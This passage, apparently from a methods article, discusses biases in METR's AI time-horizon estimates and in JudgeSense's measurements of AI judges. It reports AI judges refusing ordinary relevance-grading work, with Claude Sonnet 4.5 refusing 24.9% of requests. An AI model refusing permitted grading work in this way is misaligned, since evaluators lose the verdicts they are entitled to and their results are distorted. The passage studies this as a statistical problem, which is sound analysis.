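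The sensitivity note examines how several choices affect the 50% time horizons of recent AI models:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizon |
|---|---|
| Other curves for success against task length | Up to 35% lower |
| Private tasks only | Usually within 5–10%; 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correction for random error in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0% to 60% possible |

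None of these checks measures the effect of leaving out failed attempts. In the last one, METR adds more random error to the task lengths, measures how the horizons change and extrapolates back to lengths with no error. The added errors are as likely to increase a task's length as to reduce it, whereas leaving out failures consistently reduces the lengths. The eight-hour cap reduces the longest ones further. METR lists "accounting for baseliners failing to complete some tasks" among the reasonable changes it did not make.

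The omission matters because the changes METR tested mostly lower recent horizons, while counting failures raises them. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction for random error reduces the horizon from 12 hours to 7.6. Applying ErnestScribbler's increase of 28–47% to that figure would give 9.8 to 11.2 hours. The two corrections may not combine so simply, but the example shows that the tested changes alone could mislead readers about the likely direction of error.

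METR also left out statistical models in which a task's difficulty for AI can differ from its human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, has since fitted one to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Fithian's calculation still starts from the human times, so any error in them from leaving out failures carries over.

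### Judges that decline to grade

When an AI judge declines to grade, the tested model's answer has no mark. *JudgeSense* shows how much judges can differ in how often they refuse. In one of its tasks, 25 judges read pairs of passages from a collection of COVID-19 research and chose the one more relevant to a query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.9% of 1,000 requests and gave unreadable output for another 16.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and the other judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, refused none.

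*JudgeSense* tests the effect of rewording a judge's instructions. Rewording can change whether the judge answers as well as its verdict, so an analyst who drops refusals is selecting items by an outcome of the experiment. This can create an apparent difference between wordings where none exists.

Suppose a judge would be right on 57 of 60 easy items and 24 of 40 hard ones under either of two wordings. Under the first wording, it grades everything and scores 81%. Under the second, it refuses 30 of the hard items and gets 6 of the other 10 right, so it scores 63/70, or 90%. The second wording appears to improve the judge's accuracy by nine points, although it hasn't changed any verdict from wrong to right.

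Using only the 70 items that the judge graded under both wordings removes the false difference, because the score on them is 90% either way. This comparison is possible because the judge receives every item under both wordings, whereas a patient in a drug trial usually receives only one of the treatments. But the result applies only to these easier items. It leaves out the 30 items on which the wording had its greatest effect, because it determined whether the judge gave a verdict at all.

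*JudgeSense* makes a similar check across the three Claude judges, using only the 187 of 250 items that all three graded under both wordings. The estimated effects of rewording barely changed, which suggests that the judges' differences do not come from having graded different items. The check provides no evidence about how Sonnet would have judged the items it refused. Refusals left 130 of Sonnet's 500 pairs of verdicts incomplete, so if it had graded every item, its two verdicts could have agreed on anywhere from 48.6% to 74.6% of the pairs.

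Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from output that the scoring program could not read, which made up 32.7% of Sonnet's responses under one wording and 12.2% under the other. *JudgeSense* counts unreadable output as disagreement and removes refusals from the comparison. It separately reports how often a judge refused under only one of the two wordings, an effect of rewording that an analysis of verdicts alone would miss.

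The data provide little basis for a joint model of verdicts and refusals. Only two of the 25 judges refused any relevance items, and both come from Anthropic, so the data can't show how refusing relates to the quality of a judge's verdicts more generally.

Missing grades are easier to recover than missing answers because the evaluator still has the answers that the judge declined to grade. Human graders can mark a random sample of the refused items, along with some that the judge did grade, to check that they apply the same standard as the judge. Sending all the refused items to a second AI judge is cheaper, but if that judge is more lenient, the tested models will gain most on the topics that the first judge avoids.
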